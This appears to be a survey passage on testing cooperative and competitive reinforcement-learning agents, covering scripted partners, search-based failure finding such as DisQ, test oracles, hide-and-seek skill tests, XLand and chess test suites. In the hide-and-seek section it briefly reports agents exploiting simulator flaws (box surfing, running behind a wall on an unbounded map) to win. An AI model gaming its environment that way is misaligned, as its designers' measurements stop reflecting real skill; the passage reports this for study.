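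Scripts can also test how an agent reacts to a partner's choices. *ConventionPlay* (2026) includes a stubborn partner for a repeated game in which two players benefit from making the same choice. The partner can make only a few of the possible choices, and it copies the tested agent's last choice if that is one of them. An agent whose favourite choice is not among them will fail unless it tries others and finds one that is.

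A tester can also change the partner during a game. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025) describes an agent that estimates which strategy its partner is following and adjusts its own play. The researchers replaced the partner halfway through an episode with one that followed a different strategy. A version of the agent that formed its estimate in a fixed way became so sure about the first partner that it never adjusted to the second. That certainty would do no harm in games where the partner stays the same, so an average over any number of such partners would not have revealed the fault.

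## Generating and selecting tests automatically

People designed every test described so far, such as the blocked corridor and the partner who changes strategy halfway through a game. A program can propose situations much faster, including ones nobody would have imagined. It then needs a way to choose which situations to run and a rule for deciding which outcomes are failures.

### Why hand-written suites run out

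Even a small kitchen has far more situations than people can write tests for. In an Overcooked-AI kitchen with 20 floor tiles and 10 counters, for example, the two cooks can stand in 380 arrangements. Each cook and each counter can hold an onion, a dish, a soup or nothing. That makes more than six billion situations, before counting what is in the pots. By comparison, Ruhdorfer's adapted suite had 112 variants for two kitchens.

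Most of the situations a test could cover are of no interest, so a good tester chooses the ones that matter. But even a well-chosen suite stops revealing an agent's remaining failures once developers have retrained the agent until it passes every test.

A tester can generate any number of random starting states, but finding a rare failure can take a great many of them, and each requires a simulator run. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *DreamTest* that one test of an agent that controls a vehicle or robot can take tens of seconds. At 30 seconds each, 100,000 tests would take about five weeks on one machine.

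### Searching for failures

Search-based testing uses the results of earlier tests to choose later ones. It works as a loop:

1. Propose a set of starting states, usually at random.
2. Run the agents from each one.
3. Score each outcome, for example by how little reward the team earned.
4. Keep the starts with the worst outcomes, and make new ones by combining them and changing ("mutating") them slightly.
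5. Repeat from step 2 until the testing budget runs out.

Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026), in *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use a genetic algorithm to search for starting positions that lead to low reward. It begins with 200 random sets of starting positions and picks the two that led to the lowest reward. Each new set takes some coordinates from one of these parents and the rest from the other, and each coordinate then has a 10% chance of a small random change. The new sets replace all the old ones. With a budget of 1,000 episodes, the search runs for five generations.

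The loop helps only if similar starts lead to similar outcomes. In these experiments, the search set the agents' positions, but the game redrew the rest of the starting state every time. The agents' positions explained 7% of the variation in reward in one game and 0.4% in another. At 7%, the rewards from two runs with the same positions have a correlation of 0.07, so a start that looks terrible in one run will usually look ordinary in the next. Much of the search then goes to starts that were merely unlucky. Gross and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest letting the search control more of the starting state. A tester could also run each start several times and average the rewards.

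A search can also misrepresent an agent's weaknesses, because it keeps returning to the first ones it finds. Gross, Mazouni and colleagues (2026), in *Gimitest*, tested a policy that lands a simulated spacecraft by varying the initial push on it. Two kinds of guided search found particular clusters of failures, while random testing showed more generally that the policy was especially unsafe when the push was downwards and to the right. Testers who want to know how often and where an agent fails therefore need some random tests.

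Testers can reduce the number of runs by training a model to predict failure, as Uesato and colleagues did with their falling humanoid. Xu and colleagues trained a network to predict a whole episode, step by step, from a proposed start, then ran only the starts whose predicted episodes seemed likely to end in failure. On three single-agent tasks, this method found 22% to 79% more new failures than the best earlier predictors with the same number of real runs.

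Xu and colleagues also found two problems with how researchers had evaluated such predictors. First, the predictors learn from records of the agent's training, but many of the recorded failures happened before the agent had finished learning. When Xu and colleagues re-ran 4,547 recorded starts from a parking task with the final agent, more than half of the recorded failures became passes. Second, some searches begin from known failures and can get credit for finding them again, so Xu and colleagues counted only new failures.

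### Running a test only when the agents disagree

Gross, Betten and Spieker propose DisQ, which uses estimates that the agents already make when they choose their actions, so it needs no separate predictor.

The agents learn by deep Q-learning. Each agent's network estimates a Q-value for every available action, which is the return the agent can expect if it takes that action and then keeps choosing the actions it rates highest. The highest Q-value is the agent's estimate of the best return it can achieve. Agents that share a reward should have roughly the same estimate. If one agent's estimate is 100 and another's is 20, their estimates may be based on incompatible plans.

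Let Q_i^max(s) be agent i's highest Q-value in state s, given what that agent can observe. The total disagreement is the sum of the differences between all pairs of agents:

D(s) = Σ |Q_i^max(s) − Q_j^max(s)|, summed over all pairs with i < j.

Suppose three agents' best estimates are 100, 60 and 20. The pairwise differences are 40, 80 and 40, which add up to D = 160. If the estimates were 65, 60 and 55, D would be only 20.

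DisQ runs a test only if D at the starting state is above a threshold λ. To set λ, the researchers measure D at the start of 25 episodes and take the 90th percentile, so about one random start in ten should pass. The threshold is rough because there are so few episodes. When the researchers simulated the calibration many times, the share of starts that passed usually fell between 4% and 25%. A stricter threshold would need more calibration episodes, because 25 values are too few to estimate the top 1% well.

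Checking a start takes one pass through each agent's network and no simulation, so DisQ can filter starts from any source. In a random search, it skips those below the threshold. In a genetic search, it gives them the worst possible score, so they never become parents.

The method does not suit every kind of agent. Knott and colleagues tested Overcooked agents trained with PPO, which produces action probabilities instead of Q-values. In the usual version of MAPPO, the multi-agent form of PPO, all agents share one network that estimates future reward, so there are no separate estimates to compare. The tester also needs access to the agents' networks, which outsiders may not have.

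### What DisQ found

Gross and colleagues tested DisQ in four cooperative games. In Simple Spread, two to six agents try to cover an equal number of landmarks. In Speaker Listener, one agent can send messages but can't move, and the other has to go to the speaker's target landmark. In Coin Collector, two agents gather coins on a grid, and in Knight Wizard Zombies, a knight fights zombies while a wizard heals the knight. For each game, the researchers used both centralised training, where all the agents share one network, and decentralised training, where each agent has its own.

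Each testing method had a budget of 1,000 episodes, and the researchers repeated every experiment 25 times. Starts that DisQ rejected counted toward its budget, so it ran far fewer episodes than the other methods. An episode counted as a failure if its reward was in the lowest 5% of rewards from random testing of the same agents. Random testing therefore has a failure rate of about 5% by definition, however good the agents are.

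The clearest success was in Speaker Listener with decentralised training. Genetic search with DisQ found 1,008 failures in 4,444 executed episodes, or one per 4.4, while random testing found 1,250 in 25,000, or one per 20. The DisQ filter accounts for only part of this improvement, because genetic search without it found 2,691 failures in 25,000 episodes, or one per 9.3. DisQ is therefore the better choice when episodes are slow to run, but plain genetic search may be better when they are fast, because it found far more failures in total.

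The table shows the percentage of executed episodes that failed in seven of the 16 combinations of game, team size and training.

| Game and training | Random | Random with DisQ | Genetic | Genetic with DisQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker Listener, decentralised | 5.0 | 11.4 | 10.8 | 22.7 |
| Speaker Listener, centralised | 5.0 | 10.9 | 8.0 | 18.2 |
| Simple Spread with 2 agents, decentralised | 5.0 | 8.5 | 15.0 | 20.3 |
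| Simple Spread with 5 agents, decentralised | 5.0 | 6.6 | 16.3 | 14.3 |
| Simple Spread with 3 agents, centralised | 5.0 | 3.4 | 20.7 | 5.9 |
| Coin Collector, centralised | 8.6 | 13.2 | 15.3 | 25.0 |
| Knight Wizard Zombies, centralised | 5.2 | 4.6 | 5.7 | 5.2 |

Adding DisQ raised the failure rate of random testing in 12 of the 16 combinations, but that of genetic search in only eight. It improves random testing fairly dependably, but a tester who already has a working genetic search can't count on it to help.

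The size of the disagreement also helped predict reward in Simple Spread with two agents, where raising the threshold lowered the average reward of the selected tests. For random starts, the rank correlation between threshold and average reward was −0.95 with centralised training and −1.00 with decentralised training. A tester who can do only a few runs could therefore begin with the starts where the agents disagree most.

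### Where disagreement is a poor guide

In Knight Wizard Zombies, no method changed the average reward by more than 0.3%. The knight earns most of the reward and the wizard's first actions hardly matter, so there is little early coordination that could fail. In most failures (85% with centralised training and 63% with decentralised), disagreement never rose above the threshold during the episode.

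The result for Simple Spread with three agents and centralised training is more worrying, because the filter made the tests worse at finding failures. Random tests kept by the filter produced failures less often than unfiltered ones. Genetic search had a failure rate of 20.7% alone but only 5.9% with DisQ, so the filter must have discarded most of the starts that the search could have built on. DisQ helped in the same game with four or five agents, at least for random starts, and a tester could not have known from the method that three agents would be different.

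DisQ can also mislead testers when the agents are only partly trained. In Simple Spread with two agents, after 10 million of the 100 million steps of centralised training, the agents failed only 2.7% of the random tests that DisQ selected, about half the rate for unselected tests. The fully trained agents failed 7.7% of the tests it selected. Gross and colleagues attribute this to Q-values being poor estimates of return until late in training. But DisQ also raised the failure rate, to 7.9%, for agents that had trained for only 100 steps. Their Q-values must have been almost meaningless, so accurate estimates can't be the only reason DisQ works.

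DisQ is also limited because it checks for disagreement only in the starting state. Of 5,000 random episodes of Simple Spread with two agents and decentralised training, 291 failed. The agents disagreed at the start in 22% of these failures and began to disagree only later in another 59%. Checking throughout the episode would catch more failures, but it would require running every episode at least part of the way. It would also raise many false alarms, because the agents disagreed at some point in 38% of the successful episodes. Only about 12% of the episodes with an alarm would be failures, compared with 6% of all episodes. With centralised training, such an alarm would be useless, since disagreement was about equally common in failures and successes.

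In Coin Collector with centralised training, the tests that genetic search with DisQ selected had a higher average reward than random tests (27.6 against 21.4) but almost three times the failure rate. A tester who compared only average rewards would have concluded that the selected tests were easier. The average reward and the failure rate can both be higher if the selected starts lead to more very high and very low rewards. For example, suppose ordinary episodes all earn about 21, while three-quarters of the selected episodes earn 35 and the rest earn 5. The selected episodes then average 27.5, although a quarter of them go badly wrong.

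Gross and colleagues suspect that the genetic search causes this pattern, since the search also produces it without DisQ. However, random testing with DisQ, which involves no genetic search, shows the same pattern, with an average of 23.6 and a failure rate of 13.2%, so the filter seems to contribute to the effect.

### Deciding what counts as a failure

A person who writes a test by hand also writes its success criterion, but a program that generates thousands of starting states needs a criterion that works for all of them. Software engineers call the difficulty of finding such a criterion the oracle problem.

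A reward threshold is the easiest solution because every environment already has a reward, but it doesn't show why a score is low. The agents may have made incompatible choices, one of them may be bad at the game, or the start may have been so hard that no team could have done better. Gross and colleagues define a coordination failure as a failure caused by incompatible choices, but they say that their experiments count low rewards and can't separate the causes.

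They did check how often low reward coincided with visible signs of poor coordination over 25,000 random episodes for each set of agents:

| Sign of poor coordination | Training | Share of failures | Share of other episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents collide in Simple Spread (2 agents) | Centralised | 22.1% | 15.9% |
| Agents collide in Simple Spread (2 agents) | Decentralised | 47.6% | 21.7% |
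| Listener ends nearest the wrong landmark | Centralised | 98.6% | 64.5% |
| Listener ends nearest the wrong landmark | Decentralised | 99.2% | 64.4% |

The signs of poor coordination were 1.4 to 2.2 times as common in failures as in other episodes, so low reward and poor coordination are related. But only 5% of episodes were failures, and about 90% of the episodes with a collision counted as passes, so a tester who cared about collisions would learn little from this threshold.

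In Speaker Listener, the trained agents seem to have hardly learned to communicate, yet a threshold based on their own usual reward passed 95% of their episodes. The standard game has three landmarks, so a listener that ignored the speaker would end nearest a wrong one about 67% of the time. Across all episodes, the trained listeners did so about 66% of the time. A relative threshold finds the episodes in which a team does worse than usual, but it can't show that the team's usual play is bad.

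This also affects how to interpret DisQ's best result. In the standard game, the speaker sees only which landmark is the goal, while the listener sees how far away the landmarks are. A listener that starts far from all of them may reasonably predict a low return while the speaker predicts an average one. Some of the disagreement DisQ detected may therefore have come from long journeys, which earn little reward even when the agents communicate perfectly.

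A tester could check whether one weak agent caused a failure by re-running the same start several times, each time replacing a different agent with a more capable one. If only one replacement fixes the problem, the replaced agent was probably the weak one. If each replacement fixes it on its own, the original agents may each play sensibly but work badly together. To find out whether the start was simply too hard, the tester needs to know its regret, which is how much more a better policy would have earned from there.

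#### Comparing two related situations

Metamorphic testing avoids the need for a known right answer by comparing two runs whose results should be related. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) illustrates this with a program that adds two numbers. The program should give the same result for (a, b) as for (b, a), so a difference reveals a bug even when the tester doesn't know the right total.

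Eniser, Gros and colleagues (2022), in *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations*, adapted the idea to trained policies by comparing a situation with an easier version of it. If a policy succeeds in the harder situation and fails in the easier one, the failure was avoidable. Missing a reward threshold doesn't show this, because the starting situation may have been impossible. Gross, Mazouni and colleagues applied the method to a policy that balances a pole on a cart, making situations easier by starting the pole closer to upright. They found more than 100 cases in which the policy balanced the pole from the larger tilt but not from the smaller one.

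Somebody still has to decide what makes a situation easier. Eniser and colleagues did this by hand for three Atari-like games, for example by making obstacles easier to avoid. *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* (Eisenhut, Torralba and colleagues, 2023) derives such relations automatically for planning problems, and its method found bugs much faster than existing oracles that rely on search. Planning problems come with a formal description of every action and its effects, which most multi-agent games lack.

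A change that seems to make a task easier can make it harder if the tested agent's partner reacts to it. For example, if a tester removes spare onions from the counters of an Overcooked kitchen, a partner who would have used them may walk through the corridor to fetch new ones and block the tested agent. The tester can avoid this by using a partner whose behaviour doesn't depend on the change, such as one that stands still. Outcomes also vary from run to run, so the tester has to run the original and changed versions many times or hold the random events constant.

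Metamorphic tests also miss any consistent failure. A cook that never delivers a soup does equally badly in the hard and easy versions, so it passes.

#### Looking for unsafe events

A tester can instead list events that should never happen, such as a collision, and search for starting states that lead to them. Each test clearly passes or fails, regardless of how the designer weighted the reward. This is the natural choice when the tester already knows which events are dangerous.

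But the events have to be informative. Simple Spread and Speaker Listener have no built-in event that ends the game in failure. Knight Wizard Zombies and Coin Collector each have one, but it occurred in every episode Gross and colleagues recorded, so it could not distinguish between testing methods. Even a clear event may not be the agents' fault. If two robots start a few centimetres apart, moving towards each other, no policy could prevent the collision, and a search for collisions will soon find such starts unless the tester excludes them.

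### Selecting for variety, reuse and fairness

A search that maximises the number of failures may return the same failure hundreds of times. *Enhancing multi-agent system testing with diversity-guided exploration and adaptive critical state exploitation* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces MASTest, which therefore looks for variety in what individual agents do and in what the team does together. At critical moments, it also changes the agents' actions to see whether the episode then goes wrong. In a navigation task and in StarCraft II, MASTest found at least 50% more distinct patterns of failure than the methods it was compared with. Because it interferes with the agents' choices, some of these failures show that a team can't recover from a mistake it might not make on its own. *Diversity-oriented testing for competitive game agent via constraint-guided adversarial agent training*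 (2025) seeks similar variety in competitive games by training opponents to expose weaknesses.

Most searches also produce tests for one particular policy, and developers usually train many. Betten, Mazouni and colleagues (2025), in *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning*, propose a method called Multi-Policy Test Case Selection (MPTCS), which keeps tests that are hard for policies in general. It runs each candidate test with m strong policies and scores its difficulty as

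(number of policies that fail) / m, or 0 if they all fail.

With 15 policies, a test that 14 fail scores 0.93, but one that all 15 fail scores 0 because no policy has shown that it can be passed. To keep the suite varied, MPTCS groups tests by how differently the policies behave and how confident they are, and keeps only the hardest test in each group.

Betten and colleagues tried this on four simple single-agent arcade games, where a policy failed a test if its game ended within ten steps. They found that tests can transfer poorly between policies. In Breakout, an existing generator found tests by attacking one policy, but on average only 24% of 20 other strong policies failed each test. In Space Invaders, 88% failed, but more than 60% of the tests could not be passed by any policy used for selection, so many were probably impossible. Selecting tests with MPTCS raised the average failure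 rate by 5 to 17 percentage points across the four games and guaranteed that every test was possible.

The rule's drawback is that MPTCS discards any failure that all the selecting policies share. If 15 Overcooked agents all learned by self-play and all freeze when the counters are full, the crowded-counter test would score 0, even though a person can see at once what the agent should do. Adding a very different kind of player to the group, such as the hand-built planner that Knott and colleagues used to check their tests, would make a shared failure less likely.

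Wang and Xie (2026), in *FairTest*, search for a problem that the team's total reward can't reveal, which is that one agent earns much less than the others. If agent i earns x_i and there are N agents, they measure fairness with Jain's index:

(Σ x_i)² / (N × Σ x_i²).

The index is 1 if all the agents earn the same amount and 1/N if one agent earns everything. If three agents earn 10, 10 and 0, the index is 400 / (3 × 200) = 0.67. Wang and Xie count an episode as a failure if the index is at or below a threshold, which is 0.80 in two of their three games.

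FairTest combines a genetic search with a predictor of unfairness and a measure of how uncertain the agents are about their actions. In a game where three predators chase one prey, it found an average of 4,523 unfair episodes per run for agents trained with one algorithm, while random testing found 883. Most of the gain came from choosing which candidates to keep, since the same search without this step found only 1,046. The size of the advantage is uncertain because, in a foraging game, the reported count was more than 19,000 failures per run from a stated budget of 18,000 episodes, so it must include episodes outside that budget.

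Jain's index also gives odd results in the predator game, where each predator's reward is minus its distance from the prey. If the three predators total −1, −1 and −3, they have all stayed very close to the prey, but the index is 0.76 and the episode counts as unfair. With totals of −50, −50 and −80, one predator has fallen much further behind the others, but the index is 0.95 and the episode passes. The index measures relative differences, which suits income better than distances. An uneven split may also be good strategy, for example if one predator hangs back to cut off the prey's escape. Wang and Xie's example of a fleet of service robots in which one stands idle all day is a more convincing case for treating unequal reward as a fault.

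### A tool for running the tests

Many simulators don't let testers put them into a chosen state. Gimitest, an open-source program by Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, adds this ability. Most simulators have one function that resets the game and another that advances it by a step. Gimitest runs the tester's own code before and after each of these, so the tester can move the agents, alter what they see, check the result and record everything. The tester chooses the search method and the oracle. Gross, Betten and Spieker used Gimitest for their DisQ experiments.

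One of the demonstrations uses Connect Four, a competitive game in which two players take turns dropping coins into seven columns, numbered here from 0 to 6, and try to get four in a row. The researchers fixed the column of player 1's first coin and let two trained policies play the rest of the game. Player 2 won every time the coin was in column 0, 3, 4 or 6 and lost every time it was in column 1, 2 or 5.

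The board is symmetrical, so columns 2 and 4 are mirror images and should lead to the same result. Player 2 lost from one and won from the other, so at least one of the two policies plays differently in equivalent positions. A metamorphic check would find this without any knowledge of Connect Four strategy, but it couldn't identify which player is at fault. A tester can, because mathematicians have solved the game. Player 2 lost after first coins in columns 1 and 5, although the second player can force a win from either. Player 1 also made mistakes, since it lost after starting in the centre column, from which the first player can always win.

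## Testing competitive agents for separate skills: hide-and-seek and open-ended games

In Connect Four, a tester can look up who should win from any position. Most competitive games have no such reference, so a tester may instead check whether an agent has one skill that the game seems to need, such as remembering where an object went. OpenAI researchers did this in 2019 with agents that had learned to play hide-and-seek. Those agents are outdated, but anyone designing such a test still has to decide, as the researchers did, whether to retrain the agent before scoring it.

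### Six strategies from one reward

*Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider et al., 2019) describes a simulated playground with walls, rooms, two ramps and three to nine movable boxes, where one to three hiders play against one to three seekers. Any agent can grab an object or lock it in place, but only the team that locked an object can unlock it. A game lasts 240 steps. For the first 96, the seekers can't move and no agent receives a reward. After that, the hiders receive +1 at each step if they are all out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them, and the seekers receive the opposite. Agents receive no reward for using a box or a ramp.

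The agents trained in self-play and went through six phases:

1. Seekers chase, and hiders run away.
2. After about 25 million games, hiders push boxes together or against walls and lock them to make a fort.
3. After another 75 million, seekers drag a ramp to the fort and climb in.
4. About 10 million games later, hiders take the ramps to the edge of the playground and lock them there before building.
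5. After 380 million games in total, seekers use a locked ramp to climb onto a box, then "surf" the box to the fort.
6. Hiders lock all the boxes before they build.

The researchers had expected the fourth phase to be the last. Surfing works only because the simulator lets an agent push itself along while standing on a box it is holding. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier exploit from the same project. At first the playground had no boundary, so the hiders picked up a wall and ran backwards behind it forever. They always won, but their perfect win rate was due to the missing boundary rather than skill at hiding.

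### Why the usual measures fell short

Baker and colleagues considered three ways to measure what the agents had learned and found problems with each. Hide-and-seek is a zero-sum game, so a flat reward in self-play can mean that both teams are improving or that both have stopped learning. Reward can also fall while a team gains a skill. The hiders' reward kept dropping after they learned to lock the boxes, probably because a team of one or two hiders often ran out of time to lock them all.

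An Elo rating can show that an agent now beats its older versions, but not whether it learned a new skill or improved one it already had. Measuring how far boxes and ramps move gives more detail, but it doesn't show where they went. "Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula" predicts that good statistics of this kind will become hard to design as games grow more complex.

The later *AutoDIME* (Kanitscheider and Edwards, 2022) used a simpler playground with only four phases. The hiders' reward fell as the seekers learned to chase, rose when the hiders built barricades, fell when the seekers used the ramp, and rose again when the hiders pulled the ramp inside. A mid-range hider reward could therefore come from several different levels of skill.

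Kanitscheider and Edwards needed to compare training methods, so they measured ramp movement instead. Movement over the whole game revealed the third phase, and movement before the seekers were released revealed the fourth. With the two best versions of a program that chose instructive starting positions for the boxes and ramp, 89% and 100% of training runs reached the fourth phase, compared with 25% when the positions were random. The measure worked because they already knew which strategies to look for, so it would have been much less useful in 2019, before anybody had seen an agent surf on a box.

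### Five tests of separate skills

Baker and colleagues therefore wrote five tests of skills they thought hide-and-seek might teach. Each uses the same kinds of objects and actions as the game, but the agent is alone.

- In Object Counting, the agent can't move. Six boxes each slide left or right at random and disappear behind walls, and much later the network has to report how many went left. Always answering "three" would be right 31% of the time.
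- In Lock and Return, the agent has to find a box somewhere in six connected rooms, lock it, and go back to where it started.
- In Sequential Lock, the agent has to lock four boxes in a secret order. A box locks only when its turn comes, and the agent needs ramps to get from room to room. An agent that remembers its attempts needs at most 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 of them.
- In Construction from Blueprint, the agent has to put a box on each of one to four marked sites.
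- In Shelter Construction, the agent has to surround a cylinder with boxes. The simulator aims 100 rays at the cylinder from the edges of the room, and the agent loses 0.001 points per step for each ray that hits. Over 150 steps, an uncovered cylinder costs up to 15 points.

For every task except Object Counting, the researchers reset the final layer of the trained agent's network, which turns its internal signals into actions, and then trained the agent further on the test itself. For Object Counting, they froze the whole policy and trained only a small new classifier to predict the answer from the network's memory.

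The study compared the hide-and-seek agents with two baselines. One had no earlier training, and in Object Counting it was a frozen network with random weights. The other had been trained with a curiosity reward of 0.1/√N for reaching a state it had visited N times, so the hundredth visit earned a tenth as much as the first. The study also repeated the tests with agents saved from each of the six phases.

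| Test | Hide-and-seek agents compared with the baselines | Change from phase 1 to phase 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Object Counting | Slightly worse than the curious agents | Very good in phase 1, worse later |
| Lock and Return | Slightly better than both | Steady rise, 20% in total |
| Sequential Lock | Slightly better than both | Improved |
| Construction from Blueprint | Slightly better than both | No clear trend |
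| Shelter Construction | Same final reward as no earlier training, but slower to learn | No clear trend |

Agents from phase 1, which had never used a box as a tool, did about as well on both building tests as agents from later phases, so the advantage on Construction from Blueprint probably didn't come from learning to build forts.

### What a test with retraining measures

From the second phase on, the hiders knew how to build a shelter in their own game, yet hide-and-seek agents learned Shelter Construction more slowly than a network with no prior training. A poor result on such a test therefore shows that what the agent knew helped little in learning the new task, not that the agent lacks the skill.

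Baker and colleagues think the agents' skills were "entangled", meaning that the network had no separate fort-building ability that could be reused in further training. In their view, the agents did better on three tests because they could reuse general features of the network, such as how it represents objects. Improving on the other two tests would have required reusing whole skills, which is much harder.

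The rival explanation is that some of the tests require something that hide-and-seek doesn't teach. Baker and colleagues suggest this for Object Counting, based on an experiment with several kinds of curious agent. The agents that had learned to handle objects better did worse at counting, so counting may have little to do with skills like navigation and tool use.

Shelter Construction also differs from the game in important ways. The agent builds around a cylinder instead of around itself, and no seeker is coming. The researchers also set the input for the remaining preparation time to zero, which in a game would mean that building time was over. But in the experiment with curious agents, those that handled boxes better also did better on this test, so it does seem to draw on that skill. The rival explanation fits the Object Counting results well, but entanglement fits the Shelter Construction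 results at least as well as the rival explanation does.

Running the hiders without retraining would help separate the two explanations. A tester could put a hider in a room with one open doorway and one box, script a seeker to enter at step 97, and check whether the hider has locked the box in the doorway before that. If it usually has, the tester could change one thing at a time, for example removing the seeker, setting the preparation clock to zero, and then replacing the hider's hiding place with a cylinder. The change that makes the hider stop blocking the doorway would show what the skill depends on.

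Baker and colleagues ran unchanged agents in larger games than the agents had trained in. The hiders' reward fell only gradually when the researchers added more hiders or ramps, and hardly at all when they added more boxes. But because they scored these games by reward, the results can't show which skills held up.

### XLand: new games without retraining

*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes XLand, a DeepMind program that generates three-dimensional worlds and games to play in them. Each player receives a goal in a simple logical form, such as "hold the purple sphere" or "see the opponent", and earns a point for every step on which the goal is true. A game lasts 900 steps. The researchers trained an agent on about 700,000 games, then tested it without further training on games they had held out.

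The researchers needed to summarise thousands of very different results. An average hides rare failures and gives too much weight to games with many points on offer. The worst result is also a poor summary, because a single impossible game makes it zero for every agent. They therefore divided the agent's score in each game by the best score that a mixture of known agents could secure, sorted the results from lowest to highest, and reported every percentile from the 0th to the 50th. One agent counts as better than another only if it does at least as well at every one of these percentiles and better at one or more.

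Suppose agent A scores 0.9 in 80% of games and 0 in the rest, while agent B scores 0.7 in every game. A has the higher average, 0.72 against 0.70. At the 10th percentile, A scores 0 and B scores 0.7, while at the 50th, A scores 0.9 and B scores 0.7. Neither counts as better, because each leads at one percentile, and the 10th percentile shows A's failures.

The final agent scored 82% at the 10th percentile and 112% at the 50th. (Scores can exceed 100% because they are relative to the performance of a set of agents fixed in advance.) It earned at least one point in 95% of the test games, and the researchers concluded that the rest were impossible even for a person.

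These games came from a generator, so it is often hard to tell what skill a given game requires. Stooke and colleagues therefore also wrote 42 games by hand, including versions of hide-and-seek, capture the flag and king of the hill. In some, the other player has a fixed rule, such as following the agent around or trying to take whatever it is holding. This makes them similar to the Overcooked unit tests, but with opponents as well as partners.

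The agent averaged 585 points out of a possible 900 on the hand-written games and earned at least one point in 36 of them. One point is a very low pass mark, especially since one game rewards the agent for staying where it starts. The researchers learned more by watching the agent play. In one game, the agent has to keep a ball from rolling to the bottom of a slope without holding the ball. An earlier version of the agent kept lifting the ball and dropping it, which earned points while the ball was in the air. The final version threw the ball up the slope and often trapped it against a wall with its body.

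Another game is a form of rock-paper-scissors in which the players pick up coloured spheres. Purple beats yellow, and the opponent always goes for yellow. The earlier agent picked a sphere at random. The final agent stole the yellow sphere from its opponent and held on to it, which earns points. Neither version deliberately picked purple, so the final agent passes a test based on points but fails one that requires choosing the sphere that beats the opponent's.

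The six games in which the agent never earned a point are just as informative. In one, the other player followed the agent, and the agent had to lead it to a floor of a particular colour. The agent wasn't told the other player's goal, so it had to experiment to find out that it was being followed, and it never did. In another, the agent had to build a way across a chasm but fell in and couldn't get out. No training world had contained a pit without an exit.

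### The same games with retraining

Stooke and colleagues then trained the agent for about 30 minutes on each of a selection of the hand-written games. They compared average scores, as a share of the maximum of 900 points:

| Agent | Average score |
|---|---|
| New network, trained for 30 minutes | 9% |
| XLand agent, unchanged | 39% |
| XLand agent, trained for 30 more minutes | 77% |

On the easier version of the game with the follower, the agent went from scoring no points to succeeding consistently. The two kinds of test therefore give opposite results for the same agent and the same game, and both are correct. The agent can't lead a follower as it is, which matters to someone about to use it, but it can learn to in half an hour, which matters to someone looking for an agent to train further. The new network's score shows that the games were not simply easy to learn.

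Earlier training helped far more in XLand than it had in hide-and-seek. Baker and colleagues had predicted that agents would develop more reusable skills if they had to use them in more varied settings, and this result fits that prediction. But the goals in XLand's hand-written games also have the same form as those in its training games, whereas the hide-and-seek agents had to learn what each test rewarded.

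### Comparable tests of 2025 and 2026

Some recent agents can learn between games without changes to their networks, which complicates the distinction. *AgentGarten* (Chi, Miao and colleagues, 2026) returns to hide-and-seek with an agent built on a pretrained model. The agent receives computer-generated images of the playground and moves by writing short programs. After each round of five games, the hider and the seeker each write notes for themselves to use in later rounds. Hiders built a shelter by round 4, and seekers used a ramp by round 10.

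Chi and colleagues warn that this is not a direct comparison of learning speed with the 2019 agents, because those agents started with no knowledge of objects or tools. The rounds also show when a strategy had appeared, but not how reliably the agents use it. In another of their worlds, a wheel loader scored 30, 0, 30 and 90.9 out of 100 in four rounds in a row, with one game per round, so a single success is weak evidence of reliability. A tester could run the same situation many times with the notes and many times without them to separate what the model already knew from what it had written down.

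*GameSmith* (2026) comes closer to XLand's method. It takes language models trained by self-play and tests them on 54 unfamiliar variants of card, grid and negotiation games. Each variant changes the game's rules, size or presentation. Each model plays only 40 games per variant, half from each seat, so the results for single variants are rough.

The study's most useful control was running the same tests before self-play began. One training method produced better players than the other, but its models were already ahead when they had learned only from examples of play. A tester who tested only the finished models could easily have credited self-play with the difference.

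Other studies test whether skills learned in games carry over to quite different tasks. *SPIRAL* (2025) trained language models on simple competitive games and tracked whether separate patterns of reasoning carried over to mathematics problems. Working through cases one by one carried over almost completely, from 72% to 71%, but calculating expected values fell from 78% to 28%. As with Object Counting, the drop may reflect the test more than the model, since many mathematics problems don't call for an expected value.

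Win rates against past versions of an agent are still a common measure in competitive games. *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (2026) reports them from 1,000 games per pairing, along with how often the final agent uses each of its learned skills. The agent uses several skills in every game, so it isn't winning with one trick. But frequency doesn't show whether it chooses the right skill at the right moment. A boxer could block often and still fail to block when a punch is coming. To test for this, a tester would have to start the game with a punch already coming and see whether the agent blocks.

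## Hard positions with a known winning line, beside tournament ratings

In most competitive positions, it is hard to tell a good move from a bad one. Testers can therefore use positions with a known winning line, meaning a sequence of moves that leads to a win, and check an agent's moves against it. Chess programmers have tested their programs on such positions for decades. In October 2026, Hawili and colleagues applied the idea to teams of agents in MARL-BattleGrounds, their five-a-side combat game, and compared the results with tournament ratings.

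### Chess positions with an answer key

In chess, a winning line can hold against every opponent. Suppose White can force checkmate in three moves. For every Black reply to the first move, White has a second move that still forces mate, and for every Black reply to the second, White has a mating move. If Black has 30 legal replies each time, a program has to check 30 × 30 = 900 continuations to verify the line. If they all end in checkmate, White's first move is correct no matter who plays Black.

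Few positions allow such a proof, so many test suites rely on the judgement of chess engines, programs that analyse positions and choose moves. One example is the Strategic Test Suite (STS), from about 2008. According to jomega's *Strategic Test Suite (STS)*, it has 1,500 positions, 100 for each strategic theme, such as knight outposts or open files. The strongest engines of the time analysed every position, according to rebel13.nl, and the four best moves earn between 1 and 10 points. In one example, they earn 10, 9, 7 and 2.

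This kind of answer key can contain mistakes. In the site's other example, the entry marks one bishop move as the best but gives it 8 points and a different bishop move 10. A newer engine that found an even better move would get no credit for it.

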